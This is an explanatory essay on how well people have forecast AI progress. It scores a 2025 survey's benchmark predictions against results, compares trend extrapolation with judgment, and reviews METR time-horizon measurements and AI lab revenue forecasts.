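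Anthropic's own index became harder to use for this question. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations, down from 25 for earlier launches, and that all earlier models' scores shifted slightly. A jump of a few points on such an index may depend partly on which evaluations it includes.

By November, with several more models to examine, METR had concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also called Claude Mythos 5.2, from the next generation, a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers (METR, 2026). People who suspected an acceleration at Anthropic in April may have been right, though neither the 80% horizon nor the next public releases had confirmed it. Todd's conclusion that it was too early to tell fits this evidence well.

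### A year of scored forecasts

These cases are well known partly because someone turned out to be wrong, so they can't show how often people misjudge the pace of AI. A fairer test is to collect forecasts in advance and score all of them. The website AI Digest ran such a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people took part, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, has its own scale, where 1 is a human expert baseline.

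| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

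Forecasters slightly underestimated progress overall. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points, while scores rose by an average of 40. Forecasters expected about 84% of the gain that occurred. Of the five benchmarks, their forecasts were nearly exact on two, clearly too low on two and too high on one.

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so the survey also contains a test of a single release. The announcement raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% and the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. Those increases were more than half of each benchmark's total gain by the end of 2025. FrontierMath scores rose another 17 points in the following year, compared with 22 from o3. A forecaster who expected gains like o3's to continue would have greatly overestimated later progress.

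The survey's respondents were not typical of the public. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That half gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath, for example, but their forecasts overall were not significantly more or less accurate than the rest. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than the survey's median respondent on some measures, and AI Futures Project estimates that its quantitative measures advanced in 2025 at 58–66% of the predicted pace. For example, *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%.

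A similar survey for 2026 covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Nobody can fully score its year-end forecasts until the year is over.

### Extrapolation and judgment

The reasons forecasters gave suggest that some would have done better to extend the existing trend. The largest error was on Cybench, where many argued that the benchmark was hard or that developers would not want to publish high hacking scores, instead of extrapolating from earlier results. On RE-Bench, the more accurate forecasters tended to rely more on past rates of improvement. Some of the highest forecasts there exceeded 1.82, roughly the maximum possible score.

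SWE-bench Verified is a counterexample. Several forecasters expected a score of about 90%, because scores usually rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve. Epoch AI thought their arguments were broadly right and was puzzled when the score fell short. It doubted that faulty problems were the cause, since other analyses put the error rate at 5–10% and models had between them solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 16% of the benchmark's problems, so a lack of valid problems left to solve is a better explanation than it seemed at the time.

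Extrapolation also did well on time horizons, at least over short periods. Before GPT-5's release, Greenblatt predicted a horizon of about 2 hours 45 minutes, based mainly on the recent trend, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Cotra's simple extension of the long-run trend to the end of 2026 is also much closer to the November measurement than Cotra's judgment after Opus 4.6. But in January, Cotra improved on the trend by raising the forecast from just under 20 hours to 24 because growth seemed to have sped up.

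Neither approach predicted revenue well. The median respondent expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many respondents had assumed that revenue would grow by a factor of two to three a year, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even with the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, which the survey did not provide, their assumption would have given at most $19.2 billion.

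Accurate benchmark forecasts may also be a poor guide to how useful models will be. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

All of this evidence comes from a few years in which growth was fairly steady for long stretches, which favors extrapolation. Extrapolation works less well when the pace changes. A forecaster who extended the ECI's old trend of 8 points a year from April 2024 would have fallen 7 points further behind each year, and after two years would have underestimated the frontier's gain by almost half.
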